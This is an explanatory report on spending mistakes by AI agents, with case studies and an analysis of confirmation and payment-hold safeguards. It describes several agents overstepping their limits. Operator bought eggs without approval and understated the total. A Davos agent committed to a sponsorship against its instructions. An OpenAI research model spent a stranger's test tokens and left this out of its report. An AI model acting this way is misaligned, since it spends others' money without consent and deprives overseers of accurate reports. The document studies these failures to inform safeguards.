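# Documented Spending Mistakes by AI Agents

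## What counts as a spending mistake by an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking, ordering or paying, as well as by writing text. A spending mistake is a purchase, sale or payment with someone else's money that goes wrong because the agent acted without permission, judged the terms badly, gave in to an outsider or got the amount wrong. Reports of such mistakes began to build up in 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, and Anthropic let a model run a small office shop in an experiment named Project Vend. Many more followed in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. *The Wild World of OpenClaw* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as running on the user's own hardware and taking orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

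### How an agent comes to hold money

An agent seldom owns money. It spends the money of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The simplest way to do this is with a card that the principal has already saved with a shop. The principal logs in, the agent takes over the browser, and a click on the order button charges the card. The agent never needs to see the card number, and the order looks to the shop like any other from a known customer.

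Some users prefer to give the agent its own card. One person in Kelly's round-up gave OpenClaw a virtual Visa gift card, and Scientific American's *OpenClaw* mentions a plan to give an agent a card preloaded with $100. The card's balance is a hard limit, meaning that software or a payment provider enforces it whatever the model does. Companies can get a similar effect by setting a ceiling on each corporate card. An agent that sells needs a store account, through which it can change prices, accept offers or grant refunds, so it can lose money without buying anything.

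A cryptocurrency wallet gives an agent more direct control over money. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key can transfer money without a bank, and only the recipient can send it back. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the blogger pashpashpash describes giving his agent a wallet containing $50,000 after weeks in which it had no access to money.

An agent using a metered account spends money simply by running, with no checkout step. Language model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and cloud companies charge for computing time. Fortune (2026) describes an executive named Jenkins whose card was automatically charged $1,000 to refill his prepaid token balance each time it ran out. A prepaid balance normally caps the loss, but the automatic refills removed that cap, and Jenkins noticed only when he saw the total.

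### Access and spending authority

Suppose Nora asks her agent to order two bags of her cat's usual food from an online pet shop, where her card is on file, and to spend no more than £40. The agent's access lets it buy anything the shop sells, up to whatever the card issuer will accept. Its spending authority, meaning what its principal has allowed it to buy, sell or commit to, is two bags of that food for at most £40. This limit exists only in Nora's message and in what a reasonable person would read into it, not in the login.

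That reading can be uncertain. Nora didn't mention a delivery charge, but anyone would assume she accepted one. If the usual food is out of stock, it is less clear whether she would want the agent to buy a similar brand or ask her first.

A permission setting can give an agent more authority than the principal realises. Mint reports that in September 2026, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling. Robb later found that he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, which gave it a standing permission covering later actions of the same kind. He had believed that Muse would still ask him about each offer. Whether Muse exceeded its authority depends on whether one goes by the setting or by what Robb thought it meant.

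### Four kinds of mistake

The table gives a test for each kind, with Nora's agent as the example. The shop sells her cat's food at £12 a bag.

| Kind of mistake | Test | What Nora's agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Spending without permission | Does a fair reading of the principal's instructions cover the purchase? If it does not, a good price is no defence. | Adds a £25 drinking fountain that Nora never mentioned |
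| Permitted spending that is a bad deal | Would a careful buyer with the same information have refused the price or the terms? | Pays £19 a bag from one listing while another listing in the same shop has the same bag at £12 |
| Permitted spending that a third party talked the agent into | Would the agent have bought the same thing if nobody had asked, argued or claimed authority? | Pays £5 for express delivery at the urging of the shop's chat assistant, although Nora has food for another week |
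| Error of amount or quantity | Does the number in the order differ from the number that the agent had been told, or had decided, to enter? | Orders one bag instead of two, so that Nora pays for a second delivery |

One purchase can be two kinds of mistake. Suppose the chat assistant recommends the £19 listing as the vets' choice, though both listings are for the same bag, and the agent buys two for £38. The order is within Nora's £40 limit, but she has overpaid by £14, so it is a bad deal. A third party also talked the agent into the purchase, because the agent would not have overpaid without the assistant's claim. Or suppose the agent mistakes a case of six for a single bag and orders two cases for £144. That is an error of quantity and also spending without permission, because it exceeds the limit.

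The classification is useful because a safeguard may stop one kind of mistake and miss another. A £40 card limit would block the £144 order but allow the £38 one. A confirmation step, where the agent must get a person's approval before it pays, would show Nora both orders, but she might approve the £38 order without knowing about the cheaper listing.

The same tests apply to an agent that sells goods. Accepting a price below cost can be a bad deal, and a customer who pleads for a discount is a third party.

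### What falls outside

Fraud counts as an agent's spending mistake only if an agent decided to spend the money. AInauten's *AI chatbot fraud* summarises the case of a family who subscribed to Anthropic's chatbot Claude for $20 a month and later found two $200 charges for gift cards on their credit card bill. The article treats the charges as a scam, and no agent of the family's decided to buy anything, so the case doesn't count. If a swindler persuades an agent to send money, the agent has made a mistake of the persuaded kind, even if the swindler also committed a crime.

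A business can also fail even though each of the agent's decisions was sensible at the time. If an agent stocks ice cream for a weekend with a good forecast and it rains, the agent has not made a mistake. The test for a bad deal is therefore based on the information available at the time, not the result. Telling a mistake from bad luck requires records of what the agent knew, which few published cases include.

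Not every large bill comes from an agent's mistake. *AI agents are slot machines* describes a user who spent around €2,000 on OpenClaw in a week, largely, he says, because he could not stop sending it prompts, a habit he compares to gambling. That spending was his own choice. Notebookcheck reports something closer to an agent's mistake. Overnight, one OpenClaw installation sent about 25 requests to an expensive model to find out whether it was daytime yet. Each request carried 120,000 tokens of context and cost about $0.75, for a total of $18.75. The outlet projected a cost of about $250 a week, which works out to one check every half hour. The user had allowed the agent to run, so the spending was permitted, but a careful buyer would have refused those terms. The fault may lie as much with the program's schedule as with the model's decisions.

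### How well the cases are documented

The quality of the evidence for these cases varies widely. A developer's own report is usually the most detailed, because the developer has the transaction records and the text the model produced, and can often show why a purchase happened. Anthropic's account of Project Vend is one example. But the developer chooses what to publish, and outsiders can rarely check the selection.

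A journalist's first-hand account with receipts has less information about causes, but the journalist has no product to defend. For example, Geoffrey Fowler reported in the Washington Post that Operator placed a grocery order without his approval, a failure that OpenAI acknowledged.

Staged experiments are real events and can show that a failure is possible, but the experimenters choose the task and may choose one that promises a good story. The British mathematician Hannah Fry and her team gave an OpenClaw agent a credit card and told it to buy 50 paperclips. According to highload.tech's *Агент OpenClaw отримав кредитну картку — і злив усі паролі незнайомцю*, an account in Ukrainian, the agent found a good offer, ran into the site's bot protection and never completed the purchase, while the tokens it used cost more than $100. De Boer's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks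 Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* also puts the cost at $100. Yet the Ukrainian article ends by saying that the agent spent hundreds of dollars on paperclips, which is a larger sum and describes a purchase that, by its own earlier account, never took place.

Users' anecdotes are weaker evidence than these. One example is Codedojo's *OpenClaw*, whose author gave the program a credit card for Amazon within two days of installing it. Readers can question the person who was there, but nobody has checked the account. Viral stories without a traceable victim are the weakest evidence, and screenshots do little to strengthen them. Tom's Guide's *'If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?'* describes a Reddit post from January 2026 that accused a food delivery company of fraud and received 87,000 upvotes. When the journalist Casey Newton contacted the supposed whistleblower,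 he received an employee badge and an 18-page internal document, both AI-generated fakes.

### The $3,000 and $8,000 stories

Two of the best-known stories of 2026 belong in this weakest class. One is about an agent that spent $3,000 on its owner's wellbeing, and the other is about an agent that bought $8,000 worth of tutorials.

No first-hand account of the $3,000 purchase has come to light. The closest match is a remark near the end of *Does Clawdbot (OpenClaw) Need Eyes?* (2026), an episode of the podcast This Week in Startups recorded on 9 February. A producer recalled a post on X, sent to him by a friend, about an OpenClaw agent that had bought a subscription for "like $2,000" from Alex Hormozi, an entrepreneur who sells business advice. When the owner, whom the producer did not name, asked the agent what it had done in the past 24 hours, it explained that the purchase would make the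 owner's life better. The motive matches the $3,000 story but the amount is different, so this may be an earlier version of that story or a separate incident.

Four days later, a guest on The Gregory and Paul Show's *034 Clawdbot MANIA with Alexandra Naomi Perez, COO of Thrad* (2026) told a similar story from Reddit, again without naming anyone. In the story, an agent with information about its owner's goals bought a masterclass on the owner's card for "five digits", or at least $10,000.

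The tutorials story has a more detailed source. Sujith, in *OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake*, calls the case confirmed and credits a "Reddit Developer Forum" without a link. He quotes an unnamed developer whose agent enrolled in ten courses at $600 to $1,200 each. Ten courses at those prices would cost between $6,000 and $12,000, so the $8,000 total is possible. But the post gives two versions of the instruction. The user first tells the agent to "find learning resources", and later to find courses and enrol in the top-rated ones. The first version gave the agent no permission to buy anything, while the second arguably allowed it to enrol, in which case the mistake was in how many courses it bought and at what price. Without the original message, nobody can say which kind of mistake this was, or whether it happened.

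The Dutch website Eenvoud lists signs that an AI success story is fabricated, including an anonymous protagonist, exact sums that nobody can verify, and older versions with different details. These three signs fit the stories about courses fairly well, though Eenvoud's list is about successes and these stories are about losses. The signs don't prove that the stories were invented, since an agent with a logged-in browser and a saved card could do what the stories describe. But the stories are plausible because of better-documented cases, and they add nothing to those cases.

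### Why case collections give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of purchases. Collections of cases include only some of the mistakes and don't give the total number of purchases. Ten published mistakes would mean a rate of 1 per cent if agents had made a thousand purchases, and 0.0001 per cent if they had made ten million.

The number of documented mistakes depends on how many purchases agents make, how often those purchases go wrong, and how often someone notices and publishes the failure. A list that doubles in length may therefore reflect more use, worse agents or more reporting. Some kinds of mistake are also more likely to be reported than others. An unapproved charge shows up on a card statement, but a principal may never notice that an agent overpaid for something they asked for, so bad deals are probably under-represented.

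People seldom write publicly about an agent's purchase when nothing goes wrong. On the same episode of This Week in Startups, the developer Matt Van Horn had his agent order his regular sushi under a $20 cap. The total had risen from $19.58 to $20.73, so the agent stopped to ask whether he still wanted it. Listeners know about this only because he placed the order during the recording. An author on CUNY Academic Commons documented sending an agent to buy a pack of graphics from the author's own website, but that purchase was the purpose of the project.

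Editors then choose striking cases. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection by the British accountancy body, lists a simulated blackmail attempt alongside deleted databases and a drive-through system that took orders for bacon-topped ice cream. The collection is meant as a warning and does not compare the number of such incidents with the volume of ordinary use.

Formal databases are more systematic, but they don't measure how often mistakes happen either. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* covers the $31.43 Operator purchase and relies on a single press report. The database groups later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one as "variants". Fifty similar unwanted grocery orders could therefore appear as one incident, so the number of incidents can be lower than the number of known failures.

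The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that starts from news coverage, so counting its articles would measure press attention. Its entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* concerns Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI. The entry draws on three articles, two of them with the same headline, and an AI system wrote the summary and the reasons for classifying the case as an incident. Its labels include economic harm, but it gives no sum. The monitor also includes material that reports no harm. The entry *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026) includes an article about Chinese subsidies for OpenClaw, which the monitor labels "Complementary Information".

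METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, selects incidents by how the agent behaved. According to Mint, by May 2026 it had collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, sometimes while trying to avoid detection. This criterion suits research on whether agents stay under control. It includes an agent that spends money against instructions, but would exclude Nora's £38 order, in which the agent followed her instructions and paid too much.

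## Purchases and commitments nobody approved

Spending without permission can be hard to recognise because principals rarely state everything they allow. A manager who asks an assistant to post a parcel, for example, doesn't add that the assistant may pay for postage. A useful definition of permission therefore has to include some things the principal left unsaid, and set limits on them.

### What permission covers

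An agent has permission to do what its principal told it to do and, by implication, whatever that instruction plainly requires. One test for implied permission is whether anyone giving the instruction would expect the step and its rough cost. By this test, Nora's order for cat food covers an ordinary delivery charge but not the drinking fountain.

Implied permission depends on the purpose of the task. Suppose Nora only asks what two bags of food would cost with delivery. The agent may log in, put the bags in the basket and enter her address, because many shops show the full price only on the last page before payment. It is not allowed to press the order button, because it already has the answer. It would be allowed to press the button if she had asked it to order the food.

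An agent can mistake several things for permission to spend. A saved card lets the agent pay but doesn't by itself authorize a purchase. Silence is weak evidence of approval, because nobody could list every purchase they don't want. A principal can want a result without accepting any price for it. An agent may also believe that the principal would be pleased or that nobody would mind, but that is a prediction, and even if it is correct, the agent could have asked.

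A principal also can't authorise an agent to do something the principal has no right to do. Nora can't authorise her agent to spend her neighbour's money, however clearly she words the instruction, because only the neighbour can agree to that.

According to Fortune (2026), Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which includes some of these ideas, in the US Senate on 21 July 2026. The bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one with authority to act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable manner, and it generally requires such agents to keep real-time records of their actions. It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. Records matter because one instruction can set off actions at several companies, and each company can check only its own part. A grocery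 site, for example, can check a login and a card, but not whether the customer asked for groceries or only for a price. The bill's definition would make it easier to prove what a user had authorised, but it would not settle what an unclear instruction meant.

### The egg purchase

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes testing Operator in February 2025, when OpenAI offered it as a preview to subscribers paying $200 a month. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address.

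Operator needed to be logged in to Fowler's grocery delivery services to compare prices. To protect passwords, it paused when a site asked for one, let the user take over its browser to type it in, and kept no record of it. But when Fowler logged in, he didn't consider that Operator could then use everything in the account, including his saved credit cards.

Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to another grocery service, Instacart, and clicked around without sending him any messages. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart. The task had taken less than ten minutes, and the eggs arrived at his door.

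| Item on the Instacart bill | Amount |
|---|---|
| One dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| **Total charged** | **$31.43** |

The tip and fees came to $18.24, more than the eggs cost. Operator mentioned the purchase in its interface afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low.

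The purchase went wrong in three ways. The most serious is that Operator had no permission to buy anything. Fowler had asked it to find eggs, and the closest he came to authorising an order was his remark about adding more of them. That remark allowed Operator to fill a basket on Mercato to see a price, but not to place an order there, let alone with a different shop.

The eggs also cost $13.19, more than twice the $5.99 price at Mercato. To meet Mercato's $20 minimum, Fowler would have needed four dozen, at $23.96 before delivery and other charges. Fowler doesn't give those charges, but if they were below $7.47, four dozen eggs from Mercato would have cost less than one dozen from Instacart. Per dozen, Mercato would have been cheaper unless its charges exceeded $100. Operator could also have spent less on Instacart by skipping the priority fee, which the request didn't call for. It did decline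 an Instacart membership.

Operator also gave the wrong total. Fowler suspects that Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees, which may be part of the explanation. But Operator's figure leaves $6.49 for everything besides the eggs, and no combination of the tip and fees on the final bill adds up to that amount, so Operator can't simply have skipped a few lines of that bill. It may have used an earlier estimate or misread a number.

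Misreading would fit with another of Fowler's tests, in which he asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan. Operator told him it had found one for $13 a month, but the website showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than the $68 he was already paying. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total and noted that it would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

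An accurate total matters even when an agent asks for approval. If Operator had stopped before paying and asked Fowler to approve a $19.68 order, he would have based his decision on a price more than a third too low.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. Under the company's rules, Operator should get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, such as making a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies that Fowler's case wasn't the only one. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user, but it didn't say what caused this failure.

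The bill shows what Operator bought, but Fowler was away from his computer at the time and could reconstruct only some of the steps that led to the purchase.

### The Davos sponsorship

An agent can also commit the person it works for to spending money without using a card. In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, an annual gathering of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. The fullest account of what followed is a New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *AI agents* (2026).

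One evening, Heyneman asked his agent to arrange the speech. The agent ran on Tasklet, an automation platform from the company Shortwave. While he slept, it searched the internet for people connected with the event and texted them. It tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people he wanted to meet, and succeeded after a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. In the morning, Heyneman discovered that the agent had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. This went against his original instructions, and he couldn't pay.

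When Heyneman told the organisers, they threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend.

According to this account, the agent promised $31,000 but nobody paid it. Retellings have blurred the difference between promising the money and spending it. CommBox, a software vendor, describes the promise as spending in the headline of its post, *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here's What That Means*. The post also attributes the incident to a lack of clear boundaries on what the agent could do, without mentioning that the agent had gone against its instructions.

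Based on the published figures, the mistake cost Heyneman between nothing and $4,600. The €4,000 is about 15 per cent of what the agent promised, but he might have had to pay something to attend anyway, and the Star does not give a price for attending without the sponsorship.

*An entrepreneur's 13 hours in Davos jail* (Hoffman, 2026) independently supports part of the story. Hoffman interviewed Heyneman during the week of the event, after Swiss police had held him overnight over a prototype he had left unattended in a hotel. The interview confirms that he was in Davos, and he told her he had paid €1,800 for a roundtable, which he missed because of the arrest. He doesn't say whether that sum was part of the €4,000. He also doesn't mention a sponsorship or a deal made by an agent, but the interview was about the arrest, so this omission proves little. The evidence for the promise is the New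 York Times article, which doesn't quote Heyneman's instructions or the agent's messages.

Because no money had changed hands, Heyneman had time to object before he lost anything, whereas Fowler learned of his purchase from the charge. The agent's promise also affected the organisers, who believed they had a sponsor and responded by threatening to exclude Heyneman. Whether such a promise binds the principal is a legal question covered in a later section.

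A spending limit on a card can't stop an agent from making a promise, because the agent needs only a way to send messages. If Heyneman's agent had held a gift card with $100 on it, it could still have agreed to pay $31,000. Preventing this requires a confirmation step before the agent sends a message as well as before it makes a payment. OpenAI's rule for Operator covered both emails and purchases. Andrew Lee, the founder of Shortwave, similarly suggested to the New York Times that a user might let an agent draft any number of emails but not send one without checking first. Lee has also told CBS News that agents can shop for people, but that his company doesn't recommend using them for it yet because they are hard to trust.

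Heyneman's refusal to pay reduced the damage, but the agent had already exceeded its spending authority by agreeing to the sponsorship.

### The test-currency wallet

Fowler's and Heyneman's agents spent or promised their users' money. In a case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent used a stranger's money.

The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes an incident on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The task included deploying smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, to Sepolia, a practice network where developers test software for the Ethereum blockchain. Deploying a program on Sepolia incurs a fee, as it does on Ethereum, but developers pay it in test tokens that have no market value.

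OpenAI let the model devise its own way of completing the task but gave it no wallet with tokens. The model was not allowed to spend from any wallet it found. It tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then searched for a wallet that held some, found one it could use, and paid the fees from it. In its final report, the model said the work was complete but didn't say where the tokens had come from.

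OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, 91 days later. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* explains that the company had expanded its internal monitoring that month. Nobody has identified the wallet's owner, and OpenAI has withheld the number of tokens spent.

The case is unusual because OpenAI has a record of the model's reasoning. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes the model's reasoning about whether using the funds would be ethical, given that the means of access were publicly known. The model concluded that it could go ahead because the funds were "effectively abandoned" and the currency was worthless. According to The Block, OpenAI drew the lesson that a model may act on its own estimate of the harm instead of the owner's permission.

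The model's reasoning therefore included the question of permission, but it only assessed whether anyone would be harmed and treated the answer as if it settled whether the owner had agreed. The model had no evidence that this owner had agreed to anything, although someone who leaves test tokens where anyone can take them may well not care what happens to them. The tokens were also useful even though they had no price. The model had just failed to get any for free, and another developer might have had the same difficulty.

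The case shows that the model was willing to decide for itself whether it needed permission. With real money, the owner's protection would have depended on the model judging the harm correctly. The case doesn't show that the model would have taken real cryptocurrency on Ethereum's main network, a claim the Free Press Journal repeats. One of the model's reasons was that the tokens were worthless, which wouldn't have been true of real money.

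The model also left the source of the tokens out of its final report, which is arguably the more worrying failure for anyone supervising an agent. If the report had disclosed the source, OpenAI would have known in June what it found out in September. Tom's Guide says the model chose not to inform its developers, but the reasoning it quotes is about using the tokens and doesn't show a decision to conceal that use. The model may have omitted the detail because it had already decided it was unimportant. Either way, a reader of the report would have had no reason to look further. Operator's report was also wrong, but it at least revealed that there had been a purchase.

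OpenAI has since restricted internet access for cases like this one and extended its monitoring to alert security staff if a model gets live access. These measures don't depend on the model making a better decision next time. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but the company had little to gain from inventing an incident in which its model broke the rules and it took three months to notice.

### Whether ambiguous instructions excuse the agents

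The instructions in each of these cases arguably left room for doubt, so the people who gave them may be at least partly at fault. Human assistants also misunderstand instructions. Kyle Wild, a software engineer who uses an agent to pay his parking tickets, says in The Star that anyone who has had human employees knows they make mistakes too. A fair standard is therefore what a careful human assistant would have done with the same instructions.

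The objection has some force in the egg case, although OpenAI's rule required a confirmation before a purchase whether or not the request was clear. "Find" sometimes means "get", as when someone asks a hotel porter to find them a taxi, and Fowler had given Operator his address and logins. But Operator needed the logins to search and an address to work out delivery charges, and Fowler's request for the cheapest eggs suggests that he wanted a comparison. Even if Operator had been entitled to read the request as an order, the order was for the cheapest eggs, which it didn't buy.

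A careful assistant would have told Fowler the options and asked whether he wanted to order either. Mercato had eggs at $5.99 a dozen but a $20 minimum order, while a dozen from Instacart would cost $31.43 with delivery and a tip. The prices would probably have surprised Fowler, and he could have decided to go without eggs.

Heyneman's instructions are harder to judge without their wording. Lee told CBS News that agents can run into problems when a prompt contains conflicting instructions, and that could have happened here. Suppose Heyneman asked for a speaking slot and told the agent not to spend much, but only expensive slots were on offer. The agent could not have followed both instructions. An assistant in that position should report that it can't get a slot within the budget, because a spending limit is pointless if it applies only when the agent can succeed without exceeding it. Heyneman's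 agent also had a cheaper fallback, which was to arrange coffee with people he wanted to meet.

A careful assistant could have negotiated all night without committing Heyneman to anything. They would have asked the businessman to put his price in writing and told him that Heyneman would reply in the morning. Asking Heyneman first might have lost him the slot, but he couldn't afford it anyway.

An agent should ask before buying whenever the expected loss from going ahead, (1 − *p*) × *L*, is greater than *c*, the cost in dollars of interrupting the principal. Here *p* is the probability that the principal wants the purchase, and *L* is the loss if they don't. Suppose Operator had been 90 per cent sure that Fowler wanted it to buy the eggs, and that he would have got no value from them otherwise. The expected loss would have been 10 per cent of $31.43, or about $3.14, which seems a lot to risk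 to avoid a question that takes seconds to answer. If Heyneman's agent had been 99 per cent sure about the sponsorship, the expected loss would still have been about $310. Uncertainty about an instruction is therefore usually a reason to ask, and a stronger one when the sum is larger.

But this calculation gives the wrong answer in the wallet case. The tokens had no market value, so *L* was close to zero, and an agent following the formula would have used them without asking anyone. OpenAI's model reasoned in nearly the same way. The formula helps when an agent is unsure what its principal wants done with the principal's own money. It can't replace a third party's consent, and it doesn't justify breaking a clear rule just because doing so would cost little.

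The wallet case is also the one where ambiguity is the weakest excuse. OpenAI had left the model free to choose how to complete the task, and The Block doesn't say whether the task explicitly ruled out using other people's wallets or left the model to infer that. But freedom to choose a method doesn't normally include using a stranger's property. A builder told to finish a wall however he likes may not take bricks from the garden next door, even if they have lain there for years. The model had no evident way to ask the wallet's owner for permission, but it could have checked with OpenAI.

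A careful programmer in the model's position would have finished updating the prototype, prepared the contracts for deployment and reported that the last step needed test tokens, which OpenAI could then have supplied. Even a less careful programmer who used the stranger's tokens, thinking nobody would miss them, would have had good reason to report it.

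## How confirmation steps work and fail

A careful human assistant asks before spending money when the instructions are unclear. Developers can get a similar effect from an AI agent in three ways. They can train the model to ask, add a payment hold (software that stops every payment until a person approves it), or use a card or account with a hard limit, which blocks payments above a set amount without requesting approval.

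### One order under three designs

Suppose Nora's agent has found two bags of her cat's food at £12 each, with £2 for delivery. The right order costs £26.

An agent trained to ask for confirmation fills the basket, opens the last page and asks Nora before pressing the order button. Operator worked this way, though it broke its confirmation rule when it bought Fowler's eggs. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the blogger Willison quotes OpenAI's instructions to the model to ask before the final step of any task with effects outside the browser, but not before adding items to a cart. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* describes a case in which the step worked. Operator prepared a grocery order, reported that the ice cream was out of stock, asked whether a substitute for one brand of hot dogs was acceptable, and waited for permission to pay.

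This design's weakness is that nothing outside the model stops it from pressing the button. If the model interprets "find" as "buy", or doesn't recognise the last page as the last, the order goes through.

With a payment hold, Nora's agent can press the button, but a separate program intercepts the payment and sends her a link. The money moves only if she approves, even if the agent has misunderstood her or relied on a false claim by the shop. Meta's agent Muse has a similar safeguard. PPC Land describes a second program, Sentinel, which runs on the same machine as Muse but separately from it. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and in some cases Sentinel asks the user first. A payment hold fails if the program doesn't recognise a payment or if the user approves without reading.

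To set a hard limit, Nora gives the agent a card with £40 on it. The issuer compares the price with the balance and accepts or declines the payment. It usually sees the shop's name and the amount, but not what is in the basket. Visa has announced a more selective version. Mark Nelsen, its head of consumer products, told AARP that Visa replaces the card number with a token that only one agent can use, and that the system checks each purchase against the shopper's logged instructions before it happens. If that check works, it could block a cheap but unwanted purchase.

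The table shows what happens to five mistakes by Nora's agent. It assumes that the model trained to ask does ask, and that Nora reads the question.

| Mistake | Model trained to ask, or payment hold | Card with £40 on it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a £25 drinking fountain to the food order, for a total of £51 | Nora sees the extra item and refuses | Declines the payment |
| Orders the fountain separately, with free delivery | Nora refuses | Pays £25 |
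| Buys two bags at £19 when the same bag costs £12 elsewhere in the shop, for a total of £40 | Nora may approve, because she doesn't know about the cheaper listing | Pays £40 |
| Orders two cases instead of two bags, for a total of £146 | Nora sees the total and refuses | Declines the payment |
| Agrees by message to buy food every month for a year | The model may ask, if its training covers messages. A payment hold does nothing, because no payment has taken place | Does nothing yet |

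It also matters whether the limit applies to total spending or to each purchase. If Nora's card has a total limit of £40 and the agent buys the fountain first, £15 is left and the issuer declines the food order. She loses no more than £40, but she doesn't get the food. A card with a limit of £40 per purchase would pay for both orders, and for any number of further ones up to £40 each.

Hard spending limits and confirmation questions work best together. A hard limit caps the loss if the model skips the question, and when the question does appear, the user can stop small unwanted purchases that the limit would allow.

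### How often OpenAI's agents ask

OpenAI has measured how reliably its models ask for confirmation. Its safety report, the *Operator System Card* (January 2025), begins with a test of a version of the model that had no safeguards. OpenAI gave this version 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and one of these was a spending mistake, a wrong item in a food delivery order.

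OpenAI then tested the model with its safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the agent asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases that needed it, a measure called recall.

At that rate, the agent would make 8 of every 100 purchases without asking the user to confirm. A user who let the agent make ten purchases would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one unconfirmed purchase (1 − 0.92¹⁰), if misses were independent. In practice, misses probably cluster on particular sites or kinds of request, so some users would see several and others none.

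A purchase made without confirmation may still be one the user wanted. If the agent got 13 in 100 purchases wrong, and was no more likely to skip confirmation on those than on the rest, about one purchase in 100 would be both wrong and unconfirmed. The real figure could be higher, because a single misunderstanding can cause both failures. An agent that misinterprets a request as an instruction to buy eggs, as Operator may have done in Fowler's case, may also treat the purchase as already approved.

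The 92 per cent also covers emails, deletions and other actions. Two later OpenAI documents give separate results for financial transactions. One is an addendum about a newer version of Operator, based on the o3 model. The other is the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, when ChatGPT agent replaced Operator.

| Document | Agent | Asked, all risky actions | Asked, financial transactions |
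|---|---|---|---|
| System card, January 2025 | Operator | 92% of 607 tasks | Not given |
| Addendum, 2025 | Operator with o3 | 94%, same test | 100% |
| System card, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0%, number of tasks not given | 100.0% |

Taken at face value, the last column means that the agent would ask before every one of 100 purchases. The reliability of that figure depends on the number of tests. The 607 tasks average about 30 per category, but OpenAI's addendum on the o3 version, which reports a rerun of the same evaluation, doesn't say how many were financial. If 30 were, an agent that failed to ask about one purchase in 50 would still have had a 55 per cent chance of a perfect score.

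The July result may rest on more trials. OpenAI reports a 99.9 per cent rate for high-stakes messages in the same test, and a single miss gives that figure only with at least several hundred attempts. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts for messages or purchases.

The overall rates are less precise than they look. OpenAI first gave 92 and 94 per cent for the two versions of Operator, but the July system card gives 90.8 and 92.1 per cent. It doesn't explain the change, though it calls ChatGPT agent's 91.0 per cent an underestimate because of limitations in the test. With 607 tasks, chance alone could shift a result by about two percentage points either way, so these figures don't show that any of the three agents asked more often than the others.

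OpenAI wanted the agent to refuse some transactions rather than ask the user for confirmation. In tests, ChatGPT agent correctly refused 89.0 per cent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 92 per cent for the original Operator and 98 per cent for the o3 version. Users who relied on these refusals were therefore less safe with the newer product, although the confirmation request before a transaction might still have stopped a transfer.

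All of these figures are from 2025. Anthropic published extensive measurements of permission requests in 2026, but they cover how people respond when an agent asks, not how often it asks. Two purchasing cases from 2026 show a third problem, in which a developer has built a check but the agent's action falls outside it.

### The bikini and the store credit

Annica Benning had used an agent from the startup Instinct for about a month to shop, book flights and order cars, giving it instructions through the Messages app on her iPhone. In a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, she says that after returning a swimsuit, she asked the agent for alternatives from the same site. The agent chose a bikini and sent her a link to approve the selection. Benning says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming the purchase anyway.

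She says the agent sends an approval link for anything it buys with a credit card, but she had store credit from the swimsuit refund, and a purchase with store credit "was able to bypass the approval link". She couldn't cancel the order, and when she spoke to the newspaper she hoped to return the bikini.

If she is right, Instinct had attached the payment hold to the method of payment instead of to the purchase. Store credit is a balance with the shop, so spending it creates no card charge for a program to detect and stop. A spending limit on Benning's card would have failed for the same reason. Gift vouchers, loyalty points and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions a month later could cause the same problem. A hold on the order button would cover all of them.

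The agent also had no permission to buy. Benning had asked to see alternatives, which didn't authorise an order, just as Fowler's request to find eggs hadn't. An agent that understood this would have waited for her answer whether or not the software held the payment. Both the model and the software that should have compensated for its mistake therefore failed.

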